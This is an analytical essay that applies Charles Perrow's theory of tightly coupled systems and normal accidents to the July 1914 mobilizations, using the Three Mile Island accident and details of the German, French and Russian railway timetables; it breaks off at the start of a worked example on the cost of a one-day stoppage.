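# The July 1914 mobilizations as a tightly coupled system

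## What mobilization meant in July 1914

The July Crisis began on 28 June 1914, when an assassin in Sarajevo killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and ended in early August with most of Europe's great powers at war. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia and meant to punish it. Russia backed Serbia, Germany backed Austria-Hungary, France had a military alliance with Russia, and Britain had a looser understanding with both France and Russia. For almost four weeks the crisis consisted of diplomatic notes and conversations. Then, in about ten days, Austria-Hungary, Russia, Germany and France all mobilized. They called up their reservists, equipped them for war and sent them towards the frontiers by train, on timetables that their general staffs had drawn up in peacetime.

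Scholars have long disagreed about how far those timetables took the decision away from the politicians. The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote of a "war by timetable", and the essays in *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) show that the disagreement continues. Some writers now call the mobilizations a tightly coupled system, a term from accident research. As the sociologist Charles Perrow uses it, the term means roughly a process that cannot wait, must run in a fixed order and has little slack. Judging either description requires knowing what an army did when it mobilized, and who did what on which day.

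### Reservists and railways

Most of the soldiers who would fight a European war were at home, working, in July 1914. The continental powers conscripted young men, trained them for a few years and released them, but the men remained liable for recall. The peacetime army existed largely to train these men, and it needed them back in wartime. France had copied this system from Germany after losing the war of 1870–71. *Pre-war Military Planning (France)* (Cosson, 2014) explains that Germany's conscript army had outnumbered and outclassed France's professional one. French conscripts served five years under the law of 1872, three from 1889, two from 1905 and three again from 1913.

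When France and Russia agreed their military convention in 1892, France undertook to field 1.3 million men and Russia 700,000 to 800,000, according to the article on Russian planning in 1914-1918-Online, a scholarly encyclopedia of the war. Keeping forces of that size permanently under arms would have been ruinous. European armies had also been too large to live off the countryside for centuries, as Hamilton and Herwig (2004) point out in *Decisions for War, 1914–1917*, so food, ammunition and medical supplies had to travel with the men.

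*Mobilization-3-Planning* describes German staff work. Officers had to work with the district commands to find reservists for every unit, then feed, house, arm and clothe them. They also had to prepare the places where the trains would unload. A company needed about ten houses to sleep in, and medical officers inspected the villages and their wells beforehand. Small villages in the Eifel, a hilly region near the Belgian border, acquired long unloading ramps and far more track than local traffic could justify. During the two weeks of mobilization, a military railway timetable overrode the civilian one.

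People at the time often failed to distinguish between mobilization, concentration and attack. *Mobilization* meant calling up the reservists and equipping the army for war. A general mobilization covered the whole army, and a partial one only some districts or corps. *Concentration* meant moving the mobilized army by rail to its assembly areas near the frontier. The *attack* began afterwards, when troops crossed the border. In principle an army could mobilize, concentrate and then wait on its own side of the border for as long as its government liked. The German plan left very little time between concentration and attack, because it called for seizing the Belgian fortress of Liège at the very start. German troops were in Luxembourg one day after the mobilization order.

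The powers also mobilized at different speeds. In 1906 German intelligence estimated that Russia would need thirty days to mobilize. By 1913 the Russian General Staff put the figure at thirteen to fifteen, although contingents from the Caucasus and Turkestan would take forty days to arrive. 1914-1918-Online gives twelve days for Germany and sixteen for Austria-Hungary. These are staff calculations rather than measured times, but governments acted on calculations like them. They show Russia catching up quickly, which alarmed Berlin.

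### From the ultimatum to the British declaration of war

Austria-Hungary made the terms of its ultimatum to Serbia deliberately unacceptable and timed it for when the French president and prime minister were leaving St Petersburg after a state visit. The Open University's *The July Crisis* and LibreTexts' *July Crisis* give much the same sequence of diplomatic events from there. The sequence below adds the military steps.

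| Date | Events |
|---|---|
| 23 July | Austria-Hungary presents its ultimatum. Serbia has 48 hours to reply. |
| 24–25 July | Russian ministers resolve to stand by Serbia and decide on military measures short of mobilization. Serbia accepts almost all the demands; Austria-Hungary breaks off relations anyway. |
| 26 July | Russia's preparatory measures begin. Britain proposes a conference; Berlin and Vienna ignore it. |
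| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia. In these last days of July it carries out a partial mobilization, eight corps out of sixteen. |
| 29 July | Austro-Hungarian guns bombard Belgrade. Berlin learns that Russia has ordered partial mobilization against Austria-Hungary. |
| 30 July | At 3 a.m. the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, presses Vienna to accept a negotiated solution. Later the Tsar authorizes general mobilization for the next day. |
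| 31 July | Russian general mobilization begins. Austria-Hungary goes over to general mobilization. Germany declares a state of "danger of war" and sends ultimatums to Russia and France. |
| 1 August | Germany declares war on Russia. Germany and France order general mobilization. |
| 2 August | German troops enter Luxembourg. Germany sends Belgium an ultimatum. |
| 3 August | Germany declares war on France. Italy announces that it will stay neutral. |
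| 4 August | German troops enter Belgium. Britain declares war on Germany. |

Austria-Hungary declared war on Russia only on 6 August, by which time the war that had supposedly begun as its quarrel with Serbia had reached the English Channel. (Russian documents of the period can confuse the reader, since Russia still used the Julian calendar. In the collection on Project Rastko, a Serbian online library, a telegram from the Russian chargé d'affaires in Paris bears the date 11 July, with the western date, 24 July, in brackets. It reports a German warning to the French that Austria might resort to military measures if Serbia refused.)

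The table's entry for Russia's partial mobilization is contentious. LibreTexts and The Open University both list a "partial mobilisation" of four Russian districts alongside the British conference proposal, which dates it to 26 July. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in the forum by Jervis and colleagues, treats Russia's measures at that point as pre-mobilization and says Bethmann learned of a partial mobilization order on the 29th. That fits Manfried Rauchensteiner's *The First World War*, which describes the Russian order as a response to Austria-Hungary's declaration of war on Serbia, so on his account it cannot be earlier than 28 July. The later date looks right. The difference matters for any argument about who moved first, because the earlier date would mean that Russia mobilized before Austria-Hungary had declared war on anyone.

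Russia also had a separate legal category for measures taken before mobilization. A regulation that the Tsar approved in March 1913 defined a "period preparatory to war". The ministers of war, the navy and foreign affairs first had to agree that war was inevitable, an emergency cabinet meeting then considered their view, and the Tsar made the final decision. Van Pelt writes that the measures of late July 1914 included a partial call-up of reserves, tighter security and bases on alert throughout European Russia, including some near the German frontier. They made a later mobilization faster, and the Russians hoped to keep them secret. A German observer who saw reservists reporting for duty could understandably have mistaken these measures for mobilization.

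Russia moved from partial to general mobilization in about a day. Its senior officers had advised that a partial call-up would disrupt the arrangements for a general one, according to a conversation quoted in *Russian mobilization*.

Germany's warning state of 31 July was one step short of full mobilization, according to Digital Chicago History's *Kaiser issues a "Danger of War;" Seeks to avert war with Russia*. The accompanying ultimatum gave Russia twelve hours to say that it would countermand its mobilization against both Germany and Austria-Hungary, or Germany would mobilize too. The British ambassador in Berlin, Sir Edward Goschen, reported these terms in a telegram printed in *A Popular History of The Great War*. France received an ultimatum on the same day, although it had no quarrel with Germany over Serbia. Deutschlandmuseum's *Germany issues ultimatums to Russia and France* explains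 that this was because the German war plan began with France and could fail if it started late.

Germany, whose war plan depended on speed more than any other power's, ordered general mobilization after Russia and Austria-Hungary, and on the same day as France.

### What each army planned to do

**Germany** expected to fight France and Russia together and did not think it could beat both at once. In a memorandum of December 1905, Alfred von Schlieffen, then Chief of the General Staff, proposed sending most of the army through Belgium and the Netherlands, around the French border fortresses, to destroy the French army southwest of Paris about forty days after mobilization. The troops would then turn east. France came first because geography made a quick victory seem possible only there, while Russia was slow to assemble its army and, in 1905, badly weakened by defeat and revolution. Oliver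 Stein gives this account in *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions* (1914-1918-Online) and adds that nobody ever worked out the eastern half of the plan.

**Austria-Hungary** faced possible wars with Serbia, Russia and Italy in various combinations, so its staff split the army into three groups. In 1914-1918-Online, Günther Kronenbitter describes a small group for the Balkans, a main group of at least 28 of the 48.5 divisions for use against Russia or Italy, and a swing group of four corps that could go to Serbia or to Galicia, the province facing Russia. In a war with Russia, the army also had to hold the Russians in the east while Germany dealt with France.

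**Russia** had one mobilization schedule with two variants. Variant A was for a war in which Germany attacked France first, and it sent four armies against Austria-Hungary and two against German East Prussia. Variant G was for a war in which Germany sent its main force against Russia, and it moved one more army to the German front. Under either variant, Russia planned to attack before general mobilization was complete, partly because its French allies needed help early.

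**France** had Plan XVII, which Cosson calls primarily a plan of concentration. It brought the army to the eastern frontier and left the commander-in-chief, Joseph Joffre, largely free to decide what to do next. Since the French would not violate Belgian neutrality, he could either wait for the Germans to move or attack over difficult ground in Lorraine. French military opinion strongly favoured attacking.

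Italy had promised Germany an army on the Rhine and sent nothing.

Hamilton, in *War Planning*, objects to calling each of these a "plan", which suggests a document finished years before, and prefers "planning", a continuous and often disorderly process with changes up to the last minute. Joffre's plan was the seventeenth in a series that began in the 1870s. Russia produced Schedule 18 in 1910, replaced it with 19 in 1912, and in 1913 ratified a Schedule 20 that largely repeated the deployments of 19. In August 1914, Hamilton says, the Russian army went to war on a modified version of 19A. The German staff worked in mobilization years that started on 1 April, so the orders in force that summer dated from March 1914.

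Germany's Schlieffen Plan had changed too. Schlieffen's successor, Helmuth von Moltke, strengthened the forces in Alsace-Lorraine and dropped the march through the Netherlands, hoping that the neutral Dutch would keep trade open under a blockade. He changed enough that some historians now call it the Moltke plan. Terence Zuber argues that there never was a Schlieffen Plan, but most historians reject that.

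Revising war plans every year did not necessarily make them easier to change in a crisis, and one revision made Germany markedly less flexible. In 1913 Moltke stopped maintaining the alternative plan for a main deployment against Russia. From that April Germany had a single plan, with seven of its eight armies in the west, and its army was no longer prepared to fight Russia without first attacking France. The civilian leadership had approved the operational planning, so the army did not simply surprise them with it.

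The staff had planned the railway movements in minute detail, but the German deployment directive gave almost no instructions for the period after contact with the enemy. Army commanders received their secret orders in sealed envelopes on mobilization, and Moltke briefed the commander of the First Army on 2 August, when the call-up was already under way.

### Stopping after the order

Leaders did change their minds. Hamilton and Herwig stress that a handful of people, perhaps five to ten in each capital, made the decisions for war, and that both the Tsar and the Kaiser at one point said no before their advisers persuaded them. Governments also spoke as if mobilization could be reversed. At 2 a.m. on 30 July, Russia offered to stop mobilizing if Austria-Hungary dropped the demands that infringed Serbian sovereignty, according to the chronology in *On This Day*. Germany's ultimatum a day later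 required Russia to cancel its orders within twelve hours, which suggests that someone in Berlin thought this was possible, unless the ultimatum was meant to be refused.

The soldiers' statements are mixed. Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, the Austro-Hungarian chief of staff, had said repeatedly that he needed to know by the fifth day of mobilization whether Russia would fight. *The First World War* reports that until then he could stop or reroute the transports without losing much time. This margin was real but short, and he gave that assurance before the trains had left.

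Trachtenberg thinks it largely correct that Russian general mobilization cut off negotiations that might have produced a settlement. But he also argues that the military measures had started those negotiations, since no one took compromise seriously until war looked likely. By then the reservists were reporting to their depots. If a government had reached a compromise on 31 July or 1 August, could it still have called the trains back, and would it have dared to while its neighbours' trains kept running?

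## Perrow's theory of normal accidents

A central question in Charles Perrow's theory is whether people can still stop a process once it is under way. He developed the theory from the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on which he wrote a paper in 1979 for the presidential commission investigating it. An article followed in 1981, and *Normal Accidents* (1984, enlarged in 1999) extended the argument to chemical plants, aircraft, ships, dams and space flight. Perrow concluded that some systems will eventually have a serious accident, however good their equipment and careful their staff, because of the way their parts affect one another.

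### Component failures and normal accidents

Most accidents are what Perrow called component failure accidents. One or more components fail, and the consequences follow an expected path. He counted the design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and environment as components. When a dam breaks, for example, the flood may be impossible to stop, but it is easy to understand. A normal accident, or system accident, requires several failures that interact in a way nobody anticipated. Each failure may be small, and each failed component may have a backup.

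Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* summarizes the everyday example that opens Perrow's book. On the morning of an interview, your coffee pot cracks, you lock the car keys inside, your neighbour's car has a dead generator and a strike has stopped the buses, so you miss the interview. No single failure explains much, since on any other day the neighbour or the bus would have got you there. Perrow attributes the missed interview to the way the failures combined.

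Perrow uses "normal" to describe a property of the system, not how often accidents happen. He makes a comparison with death in the extracts from the 1999 edition posted online as *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022): "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." He thought system accidents were a small minority even in nuclear power. American plants filed roughly 3,000 event reports a year, according to *Book Review Normal Accidents*, course notes that Dick Piccard revised in 2011. Perrow estimated that a tenth of these events were accidents, meaning they damaged or disrupted at least a whole subsystem, and that 5 to 10 percent of the accidents were system accidents, which works out to 15 to 30 a year.

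A disaster's size does not make it a normal accident. In *Accidents, Normal*, a 2001 encyclopedia article, Perrow excludes the Bhopal gas leak, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* explosion and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill because designers, managers and workers had all made large, avoidable mistakes. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) also excludes Fukushima, because the utility had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. He reserves the term there for cases in which everyone tries very hard to be safe and the system fails anyway. Three Mile Island, the case he started from, barely passes that test, since he wrote that people at all levels of the company did not seem to have tried very hard. He claimed that an accident would have happened eventually even if they had.

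### Three Mile Island

The plant's Unit 2 reactor heated water in a sealed, high-pressure loop. In the steam generators, this water heated a second loop, which produced the steam that drove the turbine. If either loop stopped working, heat built up in the core.

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed the second loop stopped. The probable cause was a false control signal, set off when perhaps a cupful of water leaked in the equipment that purified the feedwater. The turbine shut down automatically, and eight seconds into the accident, control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. But the radioactive material in the core kept producing heat, so the plant still needed cooling.

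Emergency pumps started at once, but no water reached the steam generators because the valves on the pumps' pipes were closed, most likely since a test two days earlier. Two lights on the control panel showed this, but a repair tag hid one, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. The steam generators boiled dry in less than two minutes.

Meanwhile, the pressure in the first loop had risen, and a relief valve had opened to reduce it. The valve should have closed about thirteen seconds into the accident, but it stuck open, and the reactor's cooling water began to drain. After the valve failed once before, the company had installed an indicator light, which showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close. Perrow, in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), calls this a parsimonious step. The operators saw the light and believed that the valve had shut.

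Perrow counts four failures by this point: the feedwater system, the blocked emergency pipes, the relief valve and the misleading light. (The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued a week later, lists six, including human ones, so the number depends on what one counts as a failure.) Three of the four had happened before, and he thinks the staff could easily have handled any one of them on its own.

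The operators had no gauge for the water in the core. As NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains, the reactor vessel was always full in normal operation, so a gauge had seemed unnecessary. The operators instead judged the level from the pressurizer, a tank connected to the first loop that normally held water below and a cushion of steam above. When water in the core began to boil, the bubbles pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the reading rose even as the core was losing water.

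By then, large emergency pumps had begun forcing cold water into the reactor. The operators had learned in training not to let the pressurizer fill completely, since without the steam cushion a shock in the pipes could break something, so they cut the flow back. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, at one stage about 700 gallons a minute were leaving through the stuck valve and more than 100 through another line, while 50 were coming in.

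The other clues all had innocent explanations. The drain pipe below the relief valve was hot, but the valve had been leaking for weeks and the pipe usually ran hot. When the pressure briefly jumped, the operators suspected a faulty instrument, and several instruments were faulty. About a hundred alarms went off in the first minutes, and the computer's printout fell an hour and a half behind. Then the main coolant pumps started to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water, and the operators turned them off to prevent damage.

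Somebody closed a backup valve after two hours and 22 minutes. Perrow credits the insight of a person who had just arrived and had not spent the night believing the wrong explanation. By the end, more than half the core had melted. Little radiation escaped, and the NRC reports no detectable health effects.

The presidential commission blamed the operators most of all. Consultants for the regulator blamed the equipment, the way it presented information, the procedures and the training. Perrow calls cutting the water flow a "retrospective" error, because the operators had to decide before they could know what kind of accident they were in. The manufacturer's later changes to its instructions are good evidence for this. After the accident, it told plants to keep the water flowing. When another plant followed the new instructions a few months later, they proved dangerous, and the manufacturer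 went back to something close to the old ones.

His claim that nobody could have foreseen the accident is harder to accept. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had cut the water flow too. That reactor was running at only about nine percent of capacity and escaped damage. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote a memo urging a warning to all plants with this equipment, but the memo moved between departments for the nineteen months before Three Mile Island. Perrow replies that plants were sending the regulator some 2,000 reports a year, and that such a memo stands out only afterwards. That is fair about the operators but less convincing about the manufacturer, which already had the right memo and several people pressing for action on it. Perrow also points out that each plant was tightly coupled inside but only loosely connected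 to the others, which kept disturbances from spreading between plants but also kept the warning from reaching them.

### The marks of tight coupling

In the 1981 article, Perrow used "tightly coupled" almost as a synonym for "highly interactive", but the book separates the two ideas. Coupling concerns how quickly a disturbance spreads and how much room people have to absorb it, while complexity concerns whether they can foresee or recognize its path. Perrow gives six marks of tight coupling, each with an opposite that marks loose coupling.

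| Tight coupling | Everyday example | Loose coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Delays are not possible | Custard curdles if the cook leaves it to answer the door | Work can wait |
| The sequence does not vary | Socks go on before shoes | Steps can change places |
| Only one method reaches the goal | An island has a single bridge | Other methods exist |
| Little slack in supplies, equipment or people | Two commuters share one car | Spare resources exist |
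| Buffers and backups are only those that the designers built in | A lift passenger depends on the brake that the maker fitted | People can improvise buffers and backups |
| Substitutes are few, and somebody must arrange them in advance | A camera takes only its own battery | A substitute usually turns up: oil will do for butter |

The last two marks of tight coupling concern recovery. Tightly coupled systems can survive mostly the failures that somebody planned for, though some improvisation remains possible even in a reactor. At Three Mile Island, the staff kept coolant moving with two pumps not designed for the job, and one of them ran for days.

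People can also make a system more tightly coupled without changing its equipment. In 1967 the captain of the tanker *Torrey Canyon* was heading for a Welsh harbour that his ship could enter only at high water, and if he missed the tide he would have to wait five days. To save about six hours, he took a passage through the Scilly Isles at full speed. He met fishing boats and turned too late, partly because he had left the steering on automatic. The ship hit rocks and lost 100,000 tons of oil. The tide set a real deadline, but the captain used up his slack by choosing that route and speed.

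### The marks of interactive complexity

| Complex system | Everyday example | Linear system |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated parts are close together | A leaking sink soaks the fuse box beneath it | Parts are far apart |
| Several parts depend on the same thing (common-mode connections) | One power cut stops the lights, the boiler and the internet | Each part has its own connection |
| Subsystems are interconnected | A car's heater uses engine coolant, so a leak also chills the passengers | Subsystems are separate |
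| Substitutions are limited | Only one relative knows how to start the old boiler | Substitutions are easy |
| Feedback loops | A microphone howls near its own loudspeaker | Few feedback loops |
| Many controls, which affect one another | Opening the hot tap changes the flow of the cold | Each control has one purpose |
| Information is indirect | A cook judges the inside of a roast by its crust | People can observe directly |
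| Limited understanding of the process | A baker's sourdough works, until one week it does not | Extensive understanding |

Limited substitutions appear on both of Perrow's lists, so the two properties are not completely independent.

Perrow illustrates the first of these marks with another tanker, the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to be where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped in, thinned in the heat, flowed along a shaft into the engine room, evaporated there and exploded. The tank and the engine room were near each other but had no connection in the working of the ship. The crew then spread the oil by turning water hoses on the fire.

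Complexity in this sense does not require advanced technology or great size. *Normal Accidents* classes building an F-16 fighter as linear, because the work follows a planned and visible order, but a university as complex. Even an unplanned interaction counts as linear if anyone can see it coming, as when a crane operator knows what will happen if the load falls on a boiler. The distinction is a matter of degree, since linear interactions dominate in all systems. Piccard's notes suggest that a safe system might be perhaps 99 percent linear and a vulnerable one 90 percent.

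Safety equipment can make a system more complex. Perrow cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who found that engineers kept responding to common-mode failures by adding components, which then became a source of such failures. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit, a piece of metal added at the insistence of a safety committee tore loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Perrow classes this as a component failure accident.

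### Where Perrow put trains, warnings and wars

Perrow combined the two properties in a chart. He expected normal accidents in the systems in its tightly coupled and complex cell.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, power grids, rail transport, marine transport, airways, some continuous processing such as drugs and bread | Nuclear plants, nuclear weapons accidents, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions, DNA research, military early warning |
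| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, trade schools, junior colleges, single-goal agencies such as the post office | Universities, research and development firms, mining, multi-goal agencies such as welfare departments, military adventures |

Positions within a cell vary. Airways and junior colleges, for instance, are both close to the middle of the chart.

Three entries bear on 1914, each in a different cell. Rail transport is tightly coupled but linear. That seems right, because a stopped train blocks those behind it and everyone concerned can see why.

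Military early warning systems are tightly coupled and complex. Perrow's main example is a pair of false alarms at NORAD, the joint air defence command of the United States and Canada. NORAD's equipment constantly sent a test message in the same format as a real attack warning, with the number of missiles set at zero. A 46-cent chip failed and replaced the zero with other numbers. Bomber crews started their engines. NORAD established within three minutes that the alarm was false, because its satellites and radars showed nothing, but it had no monitor showing what its own equipment was sending. Governments in 1914 had no such equipment. They relied on reports from attachés, agents and border posts, and often had less to check them against than NORAD did.

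Perrow's chart lists "military adventures" as complex but loosely coupled. One plausible reason is that an expedition meets all kinds of unforeseen trouble, but its commanders can usually pause, take another route or go home. In 1981 Perrow had earlier named military adventures alongside toxic chemicals and radioactive materials as settings where a normal accident could be catastrophic. Anyone who calls the mobilizations of 1914 tightly coupled therefore has to argue the case, because the trains, the intelligence reports and the campaign against Serbia each resemble a different entry on the chart.

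Systems can also change position on Perrow's chart. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled once controllers could keep aircraft in separate, narrow lanes, and the jet engine is more linear than the piston engine it replaced.

### Central control or local discretion

Tight coupling favours central control. Events move fast, the steps have a fixed order, and only people at the top can see the state of the whole system, so those below need to carry out instructions promptly and without argument. Complexity favours decentralised control, because when small failures combine in a way that no manual covers, the people closest to them have the best chance of working out what is happening and need the freedom to depart from instructions. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, so it can be run from the centre, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so it can leave most decisions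 to its departments.

A system that is both tightly coupled and complex needs central control and local discretion at once. Perrow doubted that any organization could manage this, and in *Normal Accidents* he concludes that "we could not find a way to have both". At Three Mile Island the operators did broadly what central training had taught them, and it made things worse. Letting them improvise would also have been dangerous, since an untested action in a reactor can do great damage. Perrow found that organizations running risky systems usually centralized too much, which suited the managers and designers who made the choice. High reliability theory, a rival school, is more hopeful about what training and a commitment to safety at every level can achieve.

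### Abandon, restrict or improve

Perrow thought that better training, quality control and design would reduce the number of system accidents but not eliminate them. His other remedies change the system's structure. Engineers can remove unnecessary connections. For example, he saw no engineering need to keep pools of spent fuel on top of reactors. Engineers can also build a system from modules, so that a failure stays inside one module and they can test each one separately. Governments can move dangerous plants away from cities, limit their size or make the owners pay the full cost of accidents. The DuPont company had applied some of this thinking in the nineteenth century, when it gave its gunpowder mills a flimsy wall on the river side so that the frequent explosions went out over the water and spared the neighbouring sheds.

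All of this reduces efficiency, and systems often become tightly coupled and complex for the sake of efficiency. To decide when that loss is worth accepting, Perrow compared each technology's potential for catastrophe with what would be lost by doing without it. He would abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, restrict some marine transport and DNA research, and tolerate and improve chemical plants, air traffic control, mining and road traffic.

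Perrow's theory alone does not determine which technologies should be banned. HiddenCove's *When Accidents Are Normal* points out that airliners are as tightly coupled and complex as reactors, yet almost nobody wants to ban them. People accept the amount of harm a crash can do. Someone who thought a meltdown less terrible than Perrow did, or the alternatives more expensive, could agree with his whole analysis of Three Mile Island and still want to keep the reactors running.

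### Questions for an army or an AI model

Perrow's lists reduce to four questions one can ask about a general staff in 1914 or a company that runs an AI model, and the answers depend on what one counts as the system. In *Accidents, Normal* Perrow says that his theory best fits single, hard-wired systems, which may be only loosely connected to each other. He had just seen many computers fail over the date at the start of 2000, and those failures stayed isolated. One country's railway plan might likewise be tightly coupled internally but only loosely coupled to other countries' plans, and the same could hold for one company's model and the industry around it.

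Perrow's marks of tight coupling describe processes more than rivals, so it helps to ask in each case whether the deadline comes from the process or from somebody else's expected move. A chemical reaction cannot wait, but a government that fears what its neighbour will do in the meantime could still hold its trains for two days, at some risk. A company that worries about a competitor's release is in the same position as the government.

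In Perrow's theory, a system is more tightly coupled when its steps must follow a fixed order and there is only one way to reach the goal. Germany had only one deployment plan in 1914, and so no prepared alternative. An AI company has an alternative if it keeps an earlier version of its model that still works.

Can one part of the system stop alone? In 1914, this meant calling up some districts without disrupting the arrangements for the rest, or halting one army while others moved. Similarly, a company that withdraws a model has to know which products and customers depend on it.

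Perrow's theory depends partly on whether operators can see the interactions while there is still time to act. In July 1914 the operators included ministers, monarchs and railway officers, and much of what they knew was indirect. A report that Russian reservists were arriving at a depot did not show whether Russia meant to fight. Even on their own side, ministers who had ordered a halt would know that the order had gone out but not whether the trains had stopped, much as the operators at Three Mile Island knew only that the valve had been signaled to close.

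## Time and slack in the railway timetables

Perrow's first mark of tight coupling is that a process cannot be delayed. A single troop train could stand in a siding for a day and its soldiers would still be able to fight. Whether a whole timetable could be delayed depended on how closely the trains relied on one another.

### Building a military timetable

The general staffs began with a standard train. The German one had 110 axles, could carry 600 tons, and held up to 40 men or eight horses in each goods wagon, according to *Railroads During Mobilization-4*. The French one was 350 metres long and had 50 wagons, always in the same arrangement, so that any train could carry any unit. Lepage (2012), in *Du plan stratégique au plan de transport*, gives its speed as 30 kilometres an hour, the same as on the main German lines. Uniform speed was useful because fast trains catch up with slow ones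 and waste the space between them.

When all trains were of the same type and ran at the same speed, planners could divide a railway line's timetable into evenly spaced slots. German dispatchers could send a train every 20 minutes on double track, but only every 40 minutes on single track because returning trains used the same rails. The French allowed 30 minutes between trains, which gave each of their ten main lines 48 slots a day.

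The planners then divided the army into trainloads. During's *Strategic Movement by Rail in 1914* reports that a German active corps needed about 140 trains, a reserve corps 85 and a cavalry division 31. Most corps had 20 trains a day. Each of a corps's two divisions sent off a train every two hours for 20 hours a day, so a full active corps took about seven days. Advance parties went first, followed by engineers and supply detachments, cavalry and headquarters. Infantry and field artillery came next, then medium guns and supply columns. A French corps needed between 60 and somewhat over 100 trains.

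Stations limited the flow of trains as much as track did. If a train takes two hours to empty and another arrives every half hour, the line needs at least four places to unload. The French staff therefore gave each station fixed loading and unloading times, based on its tracks, platforms and lifting gear. It also had engineers widen part of the main line east from Paris to four tracks and build flyovers at Revigny that let three corps pass without crossing paths.

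The German railways also had to mobilize. In the first four days they moved 530 locomotives to the districts that would need them, and over the following days they sent 8,650 empty wagons, mostly eastwards. Ordinary passenger trains, crowded with reservists, kept running for the first two days, which were the days of greatest strain on the whole system, according to During. The military timetable took over at midnight, at the start of the third day.

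Civilians then lost most of their trains. Germany stopped its normal service, but its military timetable had included some local trains since 1912 to keep the cities supplied. France left civilians at most four trains a day on each line, according to *A Popular History of The Great War*. Peacetime traffic is a railway's largest reserve of capacity, because an army can always displace it. By the third day, the planners had used most of that reserve.

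### Trains, men and days

Writers on 1914 often quote a number of trains without saying which journeys it covers. Most reservists travelled twice, once for mobilization and once for concentration, so the table separates the two. The German figures come from During, the French from Lepage, and the Russian from *The First World War* and Sergeev's *Pre-war Military Planning (Russian Empire)* (2014).

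| | Mobilization | Concentration | Time to complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 20,800 trains planned over 20 days, for 2,070,000 men | 11,100 trains, about 3,120,000 men | In the west, 14 August for fighting troops and 17 August for the rest |
| France | About 10,000 trains | 573 trains for the corps already near the frontier; 2,534 in the first phase of the main movement | 18 August |
| Russia | 13 to 15 days (1913 forecast) | Lines able to carry 260 trains a day | 40 days for the most distant troops (forecast) |

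Adding the two German totals of men would count most reservists twice. The mobilization trains carried fewer men than the concentration trains, but Germany used more of them because they had many other uses, such as taking coal to the navy and moving civilians, cattle and valuable horses out of the border areas.

*Railroads During Mobilization-5* misstates two totals. It assigns the 2,070,000 men to the advance in the west, and it says that 660 trains a day were to run on each of 13 lines. The 660 is the total for all 13 lines, or about 51 each, since a line with a train every 20 minutes can carry only 72 a day.

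Lepage puts the French force at 800,000 men. That is under 12,000 men for each of the 68 divisions he lists, which is low, so he probably means only the active army.

The Russian figures are all capacities or forecasts, and they also disagree. *The First World War* lists five double-track and four single-track Russian lines to the deployment zones. Ham's *War by train timetable* gives rates for Russian railways of 32 trains a day on double track and 14 on single. At those rates, the nine lines would carry 216 trains a day instead of 260. The lines to the frontier may have been better than average. By either figure, Russia had far less capacity than Germany, and it had much longer distances to cover. Only 27 percent of its lines had double track, against 38 percent in Germany and 43 percent in France. On a single track, a late train going west also holds up the empty train coming back for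 the next load.

According to During, the Germans carried out their concentration on programme and without serious mishap, and Lepage says that the French plan worked as forecast. Both are judging whether the armies were complete on the planned day, which was possible even if individual trains ran late. Lepage also counts about 20 accidents in France, including derailments and collisions. Crews from other networks were driving on unfamiliar lines with unfamiliar signals, and the army preferred to space trains by telephone, without a mechanical interlock. Several of the accidents killed people, and the censors hid them.

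The French concentration finished on schedule despite twenty accidents in under three weeks. The accidents would have ruined the plan if every train had depended on the one in front arriving on time.

### Room for delay

The German planners expected delays, so they left four hours empty in each day's timetable for late trains to catch up. West of the Rhine, where they thought congestion most likely, they put this gap at night. They also chose the low speed of 30 kilometres an hour partly to leave a margin for breakdowns.

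There was probably more room than that. A train every 20 minutes makes 72 a day, or 60 without the four empty hours. Derrick's *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914* quotes the same figure of 60 from the historian Martin van Creveld for a double-track line in 1914. The Germans generally scheduled no more than 50 trains a day in each direction, which left room for about ten more. The South bridge at Cologne was one of the exceptions, with 60 troop trains a day.

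The French could raise their 48 daily timetable places to 56, but their spare capacity was badly distributed. The Est railway, which served Lorraine, was so close to saturation that the staff could not fit in another stream of traffic, while the Nord railway still had plenty of room. The reason was partly diplomatic, since in 1912 the French government had ruled out an offensive through Belgium, which put most of the traffic on the eastern lines.

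Some of the slack came from people's ability to improvise. In the first two days of mobilization, German officers and railway officials arranged 700 special trains that nobody had planned in peacetime. The army kept the details of the attack on Liège secret even from the railway authorities, who moved the assault brigades with only a few hours' notice while the peacetime timetable was still running. From the tenth day the Germans also held back empty trains returning from the frontier, and by 21 August they had enough to move seven corps. This reserve was for manoeuvres after the concentration and would have been little help with a stoppage in the first week.

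The staffs did not value slack for its own sake, though. In the autumn of 1913, the German railway section started calculating a timetable based on a speed of 40 kilometres an hour, to get the army to the frontier sooner. It was not ready by the following summer. If it had been, the Germans would have given up some of their margin for speed, much as the captain of the *Torrey Canyon* did. French planners seem to have thought similarly. *Stations and front*, a preliminary statistical study of Plan XVII, finds that most of the plan's troop assignments follow an optimizing logic, and planners who optimize for speed tend to treat an unused place as waste.

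### What a one-day stoppage costs

The value of a free slot in the timetable depends on how full the line already is. The following example uses illustrative round numbers, not figures from any staff's timetable.

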